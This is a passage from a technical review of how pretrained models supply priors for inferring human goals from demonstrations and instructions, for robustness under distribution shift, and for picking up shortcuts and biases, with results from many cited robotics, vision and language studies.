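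Hwang and colleagues tested this on six preferences, each for staying close to or far from the table, the laptop or the person. Some instructions left out the object ("Stay close") and others left out whether to stay close or far away ("Table"). GPT-5's suggestions included the right instruction 76% of the time, and it usually made only one suggestion. A random guess would be right a third of the time in the first case and half the time in the second, so the demonstration clearly helped.

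The masks improved too, though not in every respect:

| Instruction given to the masking model | Marked components that were relevant | Relevant components that it marked |
|---|---|---|
| ambiguous | 53% | 91% |
| clarified by GPT-5 | 71% | 88% |
| clear from the start | 79% | 100% |

Given an ambiguous instruction, GPT-4o marked many irrelevant components as relevant. Clarifying the instruction made its masks more selective, but they also left out slightly more relevant components, presumably because GPT-5 sometimes named the wrong object. The mask is still better when the user says "from the laptop" than when a model has to guess those words. On new preferences, combining the clarified instructions with the penalty gave a win rate 21.4% higher than using ambiguous instructions with no mask.

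Some of the common sense came from the prompt rather than pretraining. The prompt told GPT-5 to judge distance from a bulky object, such as a person, horizontally. It also included a worked example in which the mug travels high above the table and over the laptop, with the answer "Stay away from the table." GPT-5 also had only three objects to choose from. A real desk has more, and a user might care about one that the robot doesn't track, such as a stack of papers.

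For the real-robot test, two experts guided a Franka arm through 1,200 demonstrations of 50 assigned preferences. The researchers measured *regret*, how much worse the path chosen using the learned reward was than the best path available. On preferences that were new to the network, *Masked IRL* with correct masks had 59% less regret than the unmasked network, and 45% less with GPT-4o's masks. Mistakes in GPT-4o's masks therefore reduced the improvement by about a quarter. Repeating the test with untrained users who have their own preferences would be useful, since their demonstrations would probably be messier.

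### How general is the goal?

Even if the robot identifies the laptop as relevant, it may still be unclear how far to generalise. Keeping a coffee cup away from a laptop fits "avoid laptops", but it also fits "keep liquids away from anything that water would damage". Under the second goal, the robot should also keep a glass of juice away from a phone, but it could carry a pencil over the laptop.

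*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) asks GPT-4o to infer the general intention behind a set of demonstrations, again by contrasting them with ordinary paths. A second request uses that intention to match new objects to those in the demonstrations. If the demonstrations show someone packing a paintbrush and the inferred intention is "pack art supplies", the robot treats modelling clay like the paintbrush. Matching by appearance would instead pair the paintbrush with a dish scrubber, and matching by name would pair it with a toothbrush.

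In simulation with more than 50 new objects, *GIFT* beat the next best method by about 7% on two simpler tasks and 20% on two harder ones. The methods it beat included GPT-4o without the inferred intention, so the demonstrations gave the model information that was missing from its general knowledge of the objects.

But one paintbrush also fits the goal "pack painting supplies", which would leave out the clay. *GIFT*'s prompt asks for a high-level intention, which already favours the broader reading. Under Tenenbaum's account of random examples, if every demonstration involves a paintbrush, the absence of clay gradually becomes evidence for the narrower goal. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that language models vary unpredictably in how abstract a goal they infer, and that *GIFT* can't yet abstain when the goal is uncertain.

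### Rewards written as code

GRACE, a system from Apple, works without instructions (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026). It shows a language model successful and unsuccessful behaviour, and the model writes short Python programs meant to give the successes higher scores. The system keeps the best programs, shows the model some situations that they score incorrectly, and asks for improved versions. After many rounds, it returns the program that best separates success from failure. The language model's prior affects which programs it writes, and the system uses the data to select among them.

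GRACE was tested on BabyAI, a set of small grid worlds with tasks such as going to a red ball. With eight successful demonstrations per task, its programs scored every success above every failure, even in cases that the language model hadn't seen. An older method called GAIL had 2,000 per task and usually did worse. On a task that involved opening two doors, agents succeeded 37% of the time when trained on GAIL's reward and 100% of the time when trained on GRACE's.

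Sapora and colleagues suggest that so few demonstrations were enough because the language model has a strong prior. That is plausible, but GAIL's reward network also started from a pretrained model, a small one that reads images and text, so the comparison can't show what pretraining contributed. Writing the reward as a short program may itself help, because a short program is less able to encode strange accidental rules than a neural network is.

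A program can also separate successes from failures without capturing the goal. The researchers invented a task, OpenMatchingDoor, so that it couldn't have been in the language model's training data. Agents trained on GRACE's reward succeeded 35% of the time, against 79% for agents trained on the true reward. GRACE's reward program may have been wrong, or right but hard to learn from. The failures in BabyAI came from an untrained agent, which probably rarely opened any door. If so, "a door is open" and "the matching door is open" would separate the data about equally well.

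Near misses, such as an agent opening the wrong door, would be much more informative. GRACE can collect some by training an agent on its current program and adding the agent's behaviour to the set of failures, but the BabyAI tests didn't use this option. A user can also read the finished program and notice that it never checks the door's colour, which is an advantage over a neural network.

GRACE works less well when the state is a long list of numbers. On a simulated humanoid body, agents trained on its rewards scored about 5,900 at best, compared with about 6,500 for GAIL with 200 demonstrations. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language model has trouble reasoning about so many numbers written as text. Pretrained knowledge of what people usually want is of little use if the model can't work out from the data what the body is doing.

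### Planning backwards from behaviour

*Bayesian inverse planning* makes the role of each assumption explicit. For every goal on a list, the system plans how a sensible person would pursue it, and then checks how well each plan predicts what the person did. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, applied this to a game in which a human and a robot have to get one of four gems, some of them behind locked doors. The human can also give the robot an instruction $u$. The probability of goal $g$ is

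$$P(g\mid u,a_{1:t})\;\propto\;P(g)\;P(u\mid\pi_g)\prod_{i=1}^{t}P(a_i\mid\pi_g)$$

where $\pi_g$ is the team's plan for reaching that gem and $a_{1:t}$ are the actions so far.

OpenAI's Curie supplied only the middle term, the probability that someone with this plan would phrase their request this way. The prior $P(g)$ was the same for all four gems, so the system used pretrained knowledge of how people phrase requests, but not of which gem they were likely to want.

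In one scene, the human can walk straight to the green gem, the red gem is nearer a red door, and the yellow and blue gems are nearer a blue door. The human asks the robot to unlock the blue door. Somebody who wanted the green gem wouldn't need to ask, and somebody who wanted the red one would have asked for the red door, so the goal is probably the yellow or blue gem. Across all the scenes, an instruction raised the average probability of the right gem from 25% to 64% before anyone had moved. By the end of the scene, it was at least 98% with or without the instruction. The system's answers correlated at 0.965 with those of people who watched the same scenes.

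In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024), a robot infers a human's goal and helps achieve it. If the human asks for "the red key" and there are several, the robot picks the one that fits the human's likely plan. This method worked significantly better than GPT-4V, OpenAI's image-reading model of the time. The robot must not treat its own behaviour as evidence of the human's goal. If it has been standing still and takes that as part of the human's plan, it will conclude that the human wants something that doesn't require help.

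These systems need someone to program the rules about doors and keys. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) introduced LIRAS, in which Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash writes the rules from a description and pictures, and a separate program does the Bayesian calculation. The table shows how well LIRAS's answers correlated with people's in two other games, one about a student choosing a food truck and one about an astronaut crossing difficult ground. In the middle column, Gemini had the same written rules but had to work out the answer itself.

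| What people inferred | LIRAS | Gemini 2.0 Flash with the same rules | OpenAI's o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| what the student believed | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| what the student wanted | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| how much the astronaut valued each package | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| how costly the astronaut found each terrain | 0.75 | −0.08 | 0.80 |

Gemini could write a usable description of the situation but couldn't draw sensible conclusions from it. The reasoning model o3 did much better, roughly matching LIRAS on most versions of the gem game. But when a rule change let players reuse keys, its correlation dropped to 0.52, compared with 0.75 for LIRAS. Both models are now old, and Filbry and colleagues' later results suggest that reasoning has brought newer models much closer to correct Bayesian answers, at least when they have a short list of hypotheses.

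Exact calculation is often impractical because the list of possible goals may be endless and the system has to make a plan for each one. Some recent systems therefore leave more of the calculation to the language model. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), the model predicts what a person would do under each candidate goal and then evaluates how well each prediction fits what the person did. *MindZero* (2026) goes further and trains a model to output likely goals and their probabilities directly.

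A prior from pretraining is most useful when nobody has listed the possible goals in advance. In a kitchen, for example, the same ingredients could become many dishes. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, have a language model suggest goals and score them against what the person has said and done. If someone asks for a quick Italian dinner and boils some water, pasta and rice are both plausible, but pasta is more so. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) similarly uses a language model to suggest small programs that might explain someone's behaviour, then reweights them by Bayes' rule. A goal the model never suggests cannot be selected, whatever the person does. Ghose and colleagues' system reduces this risk by revising its list after each action and asking a question when it is still too uncertain.

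A robot might also find the gaps in a set of demonstrations by itself. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, treat features that vary widely between demonstrations as ones the user hasn't specified, and have the robot request demonstrations that address them. This method needs scenes that vary. If the laptop and the person are in the same places every time, the curved path keeps the mug's distance from each about the same across demonstrations, so both features will look well specified until someone moves the laptop.

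## When does pretraining keep a learned task working in new conditions?

Moving the laptop causes a small *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. Many shifts are larger, such as when a model trained to spot tumours on slides from one hospital is used on slides from another with different equipment, or a model trained on daytime photos is used at night. The task stays the same, so a model that already represents what people mean by "tumour" or "cat" ought to cope better than one trained only on examples of the task.

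Testing this takes some care, because a model that is more accurate on ordinary data usually does better on shifted data too. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) introduced *effective robustness* to separate the two. Applied to pretraining, it is a model's accuracy on shifted data above what models trained from scratch with the same ordinary accuracy would reach. Researchers train many models from scratch, plot shifted accuracy against ordinary accuracy, and fit a line. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, write the effective robustness of a model $M$ as

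$$\mathrm{ER}(M)=\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{shift}}(M)-\Phi\big(a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{ref}}(M))+b\big)$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{ref}}$ is ordinary accuracy, $a$ and $b$ describe the line, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative bell curve. The bell curve is there because accuracies usually fall closer to a straight line on that scale.

Suppose $a$ is 1 and $b$ is −0.5. A model trained from scratch that scores 80% on ordinary data should then score about 63% on the shifted data. A pretrained model that scores 80% on ordinary data and 70% on shifted data has an effective robustness of 7 points. Another that scores 90% and 78% has none, because a model trained from scratch that scores 90% would also get 78%. Yet this second pretrained model is more accurate than the first in both conditions. The 2020 paper therefore pairs effective robustness with *relative robustness*, the direct change in shifted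 accuracy that a method produces. No model it examined was high on both measures.

### Early evidence

In 2018, researchers found that networks trained from scratch could match pretrained ones on several image tasks if they trained for long enough. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, accepted this for ordinary accuracy but found large differences on other measures. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of ten kinds of object, their networks scored about 87% with or without pretraining. On pictures that an attacker had subtly altered to fool the network, pretraining raised accuracy from 45.8% to 57.4%. Pretraining only worked well for this if it also included altered pictures.

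They also mislabelled part of the training data. Averaged over 11 levels of mislabelling, pretraining cut the error from 28.7% to 15.9%. The error was only 14.5% when the pretraining data left out the categories related to CIFAR-10, so the benefit didn't come from seeing the same kinds of object during pretraining. However, attacks and wrong labels are rather different from a change of hospital.

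*Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) tested more natural shifts on seven language datasets. In one task, models rated how similar two sentences were. When an LSTM trained on photo captions was tested on video captions, its correlation with the correct ratings fell from 0.76 to 0.38. RoBERTa, a pretrained Transformer, stayed at 0.94. BERT, an earlier pretrained Transformer, learned from phone conversations to judge whether one sentence followed from another, and did about as well on letters. But when it learned to predict star ratings from reviews of baby clothing, it did poorly on reviews of music.

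The older models in this comparison also had some pretraining, because they used pretrained word vectors. One set of vectors, GloVe, was trained on about 840 billion tokens of text, against roughly 3 billion for BERT, so the amount of text can't explain the difference. Larger versions of BERT weren't reliably more robust than smaller ones. RoBERTa did better than BERT, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that its larger and more diverse pretraining data helped.

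Pretraining does not always help. Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022) compared ten models in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness* and found that pretrained Transformers had less robust representations than older designs on noisy data.

Tests of one shortcut helped explain where the robustness came from. In MNLI, a dataset of 393,000 sentence pairs, the second sentence usually follows from the first when the two share most of their words. But "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" does not imply "The manager saw the tourists." In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) trained models on MNLI and tested them on exceptions like this. A BERT model trained from scratch scored 49.9%, which is chance level. The pretrained BERT scored 62.5%, and the largest RoBERTa scored 77.1%.

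MNLI contains 727 such exceptions, about one pair in 540, and the pretrained models had learned from them. Tu and colleagues removed the pairs that contradicted the shortcut, starting with those that shared the most words. Once they had removed 6.4% of the training data, most pretrained models performed close to chance as well. Removing the same number of pairs at random did no harm. Since 6.4% is about 25,000 pairs, far more than the 727 exceptions, the near-exceptions that shared many but not all of their words probably mattered too.

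The same models barely improved on a second task, telling whether two questions meant the same thing. The training set for this task had only 247 exceptions, such as the pair "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?" Even when Tu and colleagues trained models directly on almost 12,000 such pairs, accuracy rose slowly to around 90%. Pretraining reduced the number of disambiguating examples a model needed, but models still needed some, and the size of the reduction depended on the pattern.

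### What the data settle and what they leave open

Cohen-Wang and colleagues studied which failures pretraining can prevent. They call a shift *in-support* if everything in the new data could reasonably have appeared in the training data, even if the proportions differ. For example, 90% of the cats in the training photos might be indoors and 90% of the dogs outdoors, while the photos the model sees in use have the opposite pattern. A model that learned to associate cats with indoor settings will then do badly. A shift is *out-of-support* if the new data contain something the training data lacked, such as photos taken at night. Their rule of thumb is that pretraining can help with out-of-support shifts but not with biases in the training data.

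The rule comes from a theorem about a very simple classifier. The classifier multiplies each feature of an input $x$ by a weight, adds up the results, and turns the total $w^\top x$ into a probability. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the loss

$$L(w)=\sum_{(x,y)}\log\!\big(1+e^{-y\,w^\top x}\big)$$

where $y$ is 1 for one label and −1 for the other. The theorem assumes that the loss has a minimum and that the training inputs lack variation in at least one direction. If gradient descent starts from weights $w_{\text{init}}$ and takes steps of a suitable size, it ends at

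$$\hat w=w^*_{\text{ref}}+\mathrm{proj}_{W^\perp}w_{\text{init}}$$

The first term depends only on the training data, because the loss has a single lowest point in the directions the data cover, and training reaches it from any starting weights. The second term is the part of the starting weights that is orthogonal (at right angles) to every training input, so it doesn't affect the score of any training example. Training leaves this part unchanged because each step only adds a combination of the training inputs to the weights.

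The red squares and blue circles make a good example. Let the first feature be 1 for a square and −1 for a circle, and the second be 1 for red and −1 for blue. A red square is then (1, 1), labelled A, and a blue circle is (−1, −1), labelled B. The two features always agree. Suppose the data fix the weights (2, 2), so that a red square gets a score of 4 and a 98% probability of A. (This requires just under 2% of the labels to be wrong. With perfect labels the loss would keep falling as the weights grew, and there would be no minimum.)

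Suppose also that pretraining gives the model the weights (2, 0), so that its score depends on shape and not colour. These weights are the sum of (1, 1), which lies in the direction the data cover, and (1, −1), which is orthogonal to it. Training replaces the first part with (2, 2) and leaves the second unchanged, so the final weights are (3, 1). A red square still scores 4. The blue square, (1, −1), scores 3 − 1 = 2, so the model gives it an 88% probability of being an A. If the model had started from (0, 2), the final weights would be (1, 3) and the blue square would have an 88% probability of being a B. If it had started from (0, 0), the two labels would be equally likely.

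Extra red squares and blue circles would change nothing, as under Bayes' rule. If the training data also include blue squares, with enough labelling errors among them for a minimum to exist, the data cover every direction and the starting weights no longer affect the result. The starting weights thus lose their influence more abruptly than a Bayesian prior, which the data outweigh only gradually.

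### Tints, flips and sketches

Real networks are not linear and researchers rarely train them to the exact minimum, so the theorem is only a guide. To test the rule in practice, Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared 78 models trained from scratch on ImageNet, a standard collection of photos in 1,000 categories, with 55 that had been pretrained on other data and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. On ImageNet-V2, a newer test set that closely resembles the original, the highest effective robustness of any pretrained model was 1.80%, even though the largest model had a billion parameters and had learned from two billion images paired with text. On sketches of the same categories, some pretrained models gained a great deal of robustness.

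These two test sets differ in many ways, so the researchers also made four shifts of their own:

- **A misleading tint.** Half of the training photos got a faint tint in a colour specific to their category, and the other half a random tint. All the test photos had random tints.
- **Changed frequencies.** Half of the categories were rare in training and common in the test.
- **An unseen tint.** Only the test photos had a tint.
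- **A flip.** The test photos were upside down.

Two pretrained models were fine-tuned, including CLIP, which OpenAI had trained to match pictures with their captions. The models showed substantial effective robustness to the two out-of-support shifts, the unseen tint and the flip, but almost none to the two in-support shifts, the misleading tint and the changed frequencies.

There were two exceptions. Pretraining did help with the misleading tint when 90% of the training photos had their category's tint. The researchers suspect that randomly tinted photos were then so rare that learning from them was almost like handling a kind of photo the model had never seen, and they suggest the same explanation for the results of Tu and colleagues. CLIP also kept more of its robustness when they fine-tuned it lightly, starting from a version that used the category names. But light fine-tuning generally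 made it less accurate on both ordinary and shifted photos.

Natural shifts are usually a mixture, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to separate the images in each test set that could have come from ImageNet from those that couldn't (out-of-support images). Pretraining helped much more with the out-of-support sketches than with the others, even after an adjustment for difficulty. However, the classifier judged that only 162 of roughly 51,000 sketches could have come from ImageNet, so one of the two groups is small. Pretraining also didn't help much with the 8,080 out-of-support images in ImageNet-V2. The researchers point out that these still look a lot like ImageNet images, and that models may do worse on them only because they are harder. If so, pretraining helps with unfamiliar images only when their unfamiliarity is what causes the errors.

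One satellite image dataset had two problems. The training images were from 2002 to 2012 while the test images were from 2016 and 2017, and some regions had far fewer images than others. Pretraining helped, and so did retraining the network's last layer with every region weighted equally. The two methods mostly corrected errors on different images, and combining them gave the highest effective robustness.

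### Sixty-four faces

If pretraining handles unfamiliar inputs, a fine-tuning dataset may not need to be varied, only free of misleading patterns, and a small dataset is much easier to clean up than a large one. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos in which 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond. A model that learns to recognise hair colour from CelebA can use gender as a shortcut, and will then tend to misclassify blond men. The researchers therefore measured *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy among blond women, other women, blond men and other men.

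CLIP fine-tuned on the whole of CelebA was hardly more robust than models trained from scratch. The researchers took photos of women and used an image editor to make a copy of each with the opposite hair colour, keeping only the edits inside the hair so that each pair was otherwise the same. Fine-tuning CLIP on just 64 of these pictures produced a model that was accurate and much more robust than the one fine-tuned on the whole dataset. It also worked better on men than training from scratch would predict, although the fine-tuning pictures included no men.

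The two photos in each edited pair have the same face, age and background, so only hair colour can explain their different labels. Networks trained from scratch on these photos were also robust, but they were much less accurate, even when trained on many more edited photos. Using equal numbers of photos of blond and non-blond women also worked, though not as well as editing.

The model had slightly more information than 64 labeled photos. It began as a classifier built from the words "blond" and "non-blond", so it had a description of the task before it saw any labels. The researchers also chose the training settings by trying them on many different samples from a pool of 16,000 pictures, which a user with only 64 photos couldn't do. Still, choosing examples that break the misleading pattern clearly mattered more than having a lot of examples.

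### Why a large dataset can defeat a good prior

The same prior can determine which feature a model learns from ten examples and have almost no effect when there are a million. This probably depends less on the number of examples than on whether the features ever vary separately. Color and shape never do in a handful of red squares and blue circles, but a large collection of real photos almost always includes some indoor dogs and outdoor cats. Whether those photos help or hurt depends on whether the animal or the setting predicts the labels better.

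Suppose many of the photos are small and dim. The animal's visible features indicate the right label 80% of the time, the background does so 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. In 100 photos, the two cues disagree about 26 times, with the background right in 18 of those cases and the animal in 8. For a learner choosing between the two rules, each disagreement again changes the odds by a factor of 19 at 5% label noise. The background's surplus of ten multiplies the odds in its favour by about 6 trillion, which is enough to outweigh any sensible prior. With only ten photos, the expected surplus is one, so a learner that starts at 999 to 1 in favour of the animal would still go by the animal.

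A learner can also combine the cues instead of choosing between them. The best weights for these data are the log odds of each cue being right, which are $\log 4\approx1.4$ for the animal and $\log 9\approx2.2$ for the background. The background has the larger weight, so it still decides the answer whenever the cues disagree, and the classifier is right on 90% of the training data. A classifier that ignored the background would be right on only 80%. If the pattern later reverses, so that the background is wrong 90% of the time, the first classifier drops to 10% and the second stays at 80%. Training on the biased data could not favour the second classifier, because its advantage appears only after the shift. In the discussion of *Alignment By Default*, training likewise favoured the raters' approval over people's real values because approval fitted the labels better.

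This also suggests one way pretraining could help with an in-support shift. If it let the model recognise the animal correctly 99% of the time, the animal's weight would rise to about 4.6, and the model would follow the animal whenever the animal and background indicated different labels. The theorem doesn't cover this possibility because it treats the features as fixed. Effective robustness might not capture the improvement either, because a model that recognises animals better is also more accurate on ordinary photos, and the measure subtracts the accuracy under shift that this would predict.

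### Shortcuts that survive fine-tuning

More recent studies mostly find that fine-tuning leaves a shortcut in place if the shortcut keeps working on the training data. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) tracked one attention head in a chest X-ray model. An attention head is a component that helps determine which parts of the picture the network uses. Before fine-tuning, this head relied on annotations in the corner in 123 of 200 X-rays. After full fine-tuning, it did so in 125, including 121 of the original 123. The annotations predicted the labels throughout, so training never penalised the model for using them.

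The behaviour of one head doesn't prove that the model's final answer depends on the corner, though. The review *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) similarly notes that being able to identify the hospital from a network's internal signals does not show that the network uses the hospital to make its diagnosis. To show that it does, one has to change the cue and see whether the prediction changes.

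Larger models don't seem to escape the problem. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) trained Llama models with between 3 and 70 billion parameters on data with different amounts of spurious correlation. In one instruction-following task, with training on pairs of better and worse answers, average accuracy was 40.1% at 10% spurious correlation and 37.1% at 90%. The largest model's accuracy dropped the most, from 42.4% to 38.2%. These drops are modest, and some other combinations of task and method showed none. The study didn't include models trained from scratch, so its results can't show how much pretraining reduced the effect.

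Fine-tuning on examples that contradict some shortcuts can also make a model less prone to others. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned models that read images and text on a varied set of such examples, and their accuracy improved on spurious correlations that weren't in the set. However, the models got worse at ordinary pictures without a misleading cue. Mixing ordinary pictures into the training data reversed much of that decline but also lost some of the improvement on spurious correlations.

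### Blood cells from a new scanner

The rule of thumb favours pretraining when the change is something like a new scanner. Sharma and Tapadiva (2026) tested 15 pretrained image models on five types of white blood cell in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* They kept each model *frozen*, meaning its weights didn't change, and trained only a simple classifier on top of it with pictures from one source. They then tested each classifier on three other collections, made with different equipment. The table gives some of the scores, averaged over the five cell types, where 1 is perfect.

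| Model | Same source | Matek | MLL23 | Raabin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedDino, pretrained on red blood cells | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| DinoBloom-L, pretrained on blood cells | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| DINOv2-B, pretrained on general pictures | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| CLIP-B/16, pretrained on pictures with captions | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| ResNet-18, trained from scratch | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.10 |

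On MLL23 and Raabin, all 15 pretrained models did better than the ResNet trained from scratch, some by a wide margin. On Matek, ten of the 15 did worse. Three of the five that did better were versions of DinoBloom, whose pretraining data included images from Matek. The comparison isn't clean, because the models have different designs and training could adjust all of the ResNet's weights. One network trained from scratch is also too few to fit the line needed to calculate effective robustness. But even when pretraining helped, the models were far from reliable on new sources. All the pretrained models were close to perfect on the original source, and none scored above 0.71 on any of the other three.

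The models' confidence scores also gave little warning of their errors on new sources. Confidence differed from accuracy by an average of 0.4 percentage points on the original source and 35 on the new ones, where the models were overconfident. A laboratory that tested such a system only on its own slides would have no reason to expect this, and the model with the best score on the original source came tenth on MLL23.

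Earlier work had shown that the choice of pretraining affects how well a model works at a new hospital. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness*, fine-tuned seven pretrained models to find tumours on tissue slides and tested them on slides from a new hospital. With ordinary data augmentation (small random changes to the training pictures), the scores ranged from 85.5% to 93.9%. The lowest score came from a network pretrained on about 1.3 million pictures, and one of the highest came from a network of the same design pretrained on about 14 million.

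Pretraining also matters less as data from the new conditions accumulate. *How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?* (2026) studied networks that predict airflow and the forces it produces. With 1,000 examples of a new shape, a network trained from scratch had 1.40 times as much error in predicted lift as a pretrained one. When the new case also required a different way of modelling the flow, the ratio was only 1.25. With the full data for the new shape, the pretrained network's advantage in predicting lift almost disappeared.

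Something can be new to the fine-tuning data but familiar from pretraining, as upside-down photos or sketches may be to a model like CLIP. The theory offers much less when something is new to both. The guarantees in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (2025) hold only if the tasks in a model's prompts fall within the range of its pretraining tasks, so they cover a frequency shift within that range but not a new kind of task.

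### How much of the pretrained model to change

If fine-tuning on biased data overwrites a good prior, it seems sensible to change the pretrained model as little as possible. Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that pretrained models used without fine-tuning, or with only their last layer retrained, are often more robust than fully fine-tuned ones, but usually less accurate on ordinary data. Averaging the weights of the original and fine-tuned models can keep some of the robustness and some of the accuracy. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) limits how far fine-tuning may alter CLIP's internal features. The resulting model scored 82.9% on ImageNet. Its average accuracy under shift was the best, but only 0.2 points above that of weight averaging, an earlier method.

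Changing a pretrained model less during fine-tuning doesn't always make it more robust. *MedFM-Robust* (2026) tested medical models on images with 40 kinds of disturbance. Models fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, lost nearly twice as much accuracy as fully fine-tuned models. The original features can also be part of the problem, and freezing the model preserves them. *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025), a review, describes evidence that many pretrained models for tissue slides represent traces of the medical centre more strongly than the biology.

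In that situation, more fine-tuning can help if it specifically targets robustness. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) fine-tuned tissue models this way, and every one of them improved its overall rank across the benchmarks. The review of adaptation methods in medical imaging describes another option, which leaves the tissue model frozen and filters information about the hospital out of its output. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, filtering lowered the score for identifying the hospital from 0.948 to 0.579, while the score for identifying the disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. The review concludes that success depends on which information training encourages a model to keep, rather than on how many weights it changes. It also warns that filtering can remove real differences between groups of patients along with the hospital information.

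A system given very stable features from a frozen pretrained model won't necessarily use them. Diaz, Golland and colleagues (2026), in *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization*, trained networks to outline organs and other structures in 3D scans. Each network received both the raw scan and the output of a frozen pretrained model, which changes little from one type of scanner to another. The raw scan was more informative within the training data, so the networks relied on it too heavily and failed on new kinds of scan. Using only the stable features didn't solve the problem, because they leave out details that help on any scanner.

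Their solution was to hide parts of the input at random during training. In a simplified version, the network sometimes sees both sources and sometimes just one, and the loss is

$$L=\pi_{\text{both}}R_{\text{both}}+\pi_{\text{raw}}R_{\text{raw}}+\pi_{\text{stable}}R_{\text{stable}}$$

where each $R$ is the average error with that input and each $\pi$ is how often it occurs. A network that ignores the stable features does badly whenever they are all it has, so the last term pushes it to learn from them. Diaz and colleagues report strong gains on new kinds of scan, with no need for data from the new scanner. The pretrained features were the same with and without the hiding. What changed was that the training gave the network a reason to use them.

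## Which human shortcuts and biases does pretraining bring in?

The quality of the training data limits the quality of pretrained features. A language model's training text contains accidental patterns, such as a sentence form common in geography quizzes. It also contains social stereotypes, such as the assumption that a nurse is a woman, and human reasoning errors, such as accepting an argument because its conclusion sounds true.

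Accidental patterns, stereotypes and common mistakes affect few-example tasks in different ways, though people often call all of them "bias". People almost never intend an accidental pattern, so a model that follows one is wrong. A stereotype may be common in human writing but irrelevant to what this user wants. The user may share a common mistake, in which case a model that also makes it can infer exactly what the user means and still give a wrong answer.

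### Grammar that gives the subject away

Even patterns unrelated to meaning can help a model predict the next word. If questions of the form "Where is X located?" nearly always ask for a country, the form alone is a useful clue. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) gives the example of a model that answers "France" both to "Where is Paris located?" and to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same grammatical pattern but no meaning.

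To measure the effect, they built a dataset in which grammar and subject always went together. It had 21,606 examples linking pairs of things, such as a place and its country, and each type of link had its own sentence pattern. They kept the wording vague, as in "X is generally understood to have a fundamental association with Y", so that it wouldn't reveal the type of link. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo 2, an open family of language models, on these examples, then tested how often the models completed a pair correctly in its usual sentence pattern and in a pattern from another subject. The table shows the results for the smallest and largest instruction-tuned models.

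| Change to the sentence | 1B, usual pattern | 1B, other pattern | 13B, usual pattern | 13B, other pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 93% | 42% | 94% | 40% |
| synonyms | 91% | 40% | 93% | 42% |
| antonyms | 90% | 41% | 93% | 56% |
| random words, same grammar | 24% | 25% | 13% | 24% |
| reworded with different grammar | 53% | 44% | 84% | 50% |

Both models' scores fell by more than 50 points when a question used another subject's sentence pattern, so size didn't help. When the pattern was the usual one for the subject, replacing words with their opposites made almost no difference. Random words did ruin the answers, though, so "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" is an extreme case for these models.

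The correlation in this experiment came from fine-tuning, so the results show how easily a pretrained model adopts such a pattern, but not how many it already has from pretraining. Because the wording was vague, grammar was one of the few clues to which link the sentence was about, so relying on it was a fairly reasonable inference from misleading data. A short prompt can create the same ambiguity. If a user labels four customer messages "urgent" and all four happen to be questions, "sort by grammar" fits as well as "sort by urgency", and a model that has learned to associate grammar with topics may give the wrong rule more weight.

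Shaib and colleagues also looked for the effect in existing models, using sentence templates from FLAN v2, a public collection of instruction-tuning data. In a tweet sentiment task with synonyms swapped in, OLMo 2 7B scored 85% on templates that counted as familiar and 48% on the others. GPT-4o's score fell from 69% to 36%. On a second task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, Llama 4 Maverick's score fell only from 84% to 81%.

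The figures for GPT-4o and Llama 4 are hard to interpret because the models' makers haven't disclosed whether the training data included FLAN v2. Another weakness is that the method counts a template as familiar if the model answered correctly with it and as unfamiliar if the model failed. A template that already caused a failure will probably cause more failures when a few words change, whatever the reason for the first failure, so any model that is sensitive to wording would show some drop. The study also left out reasoning models.

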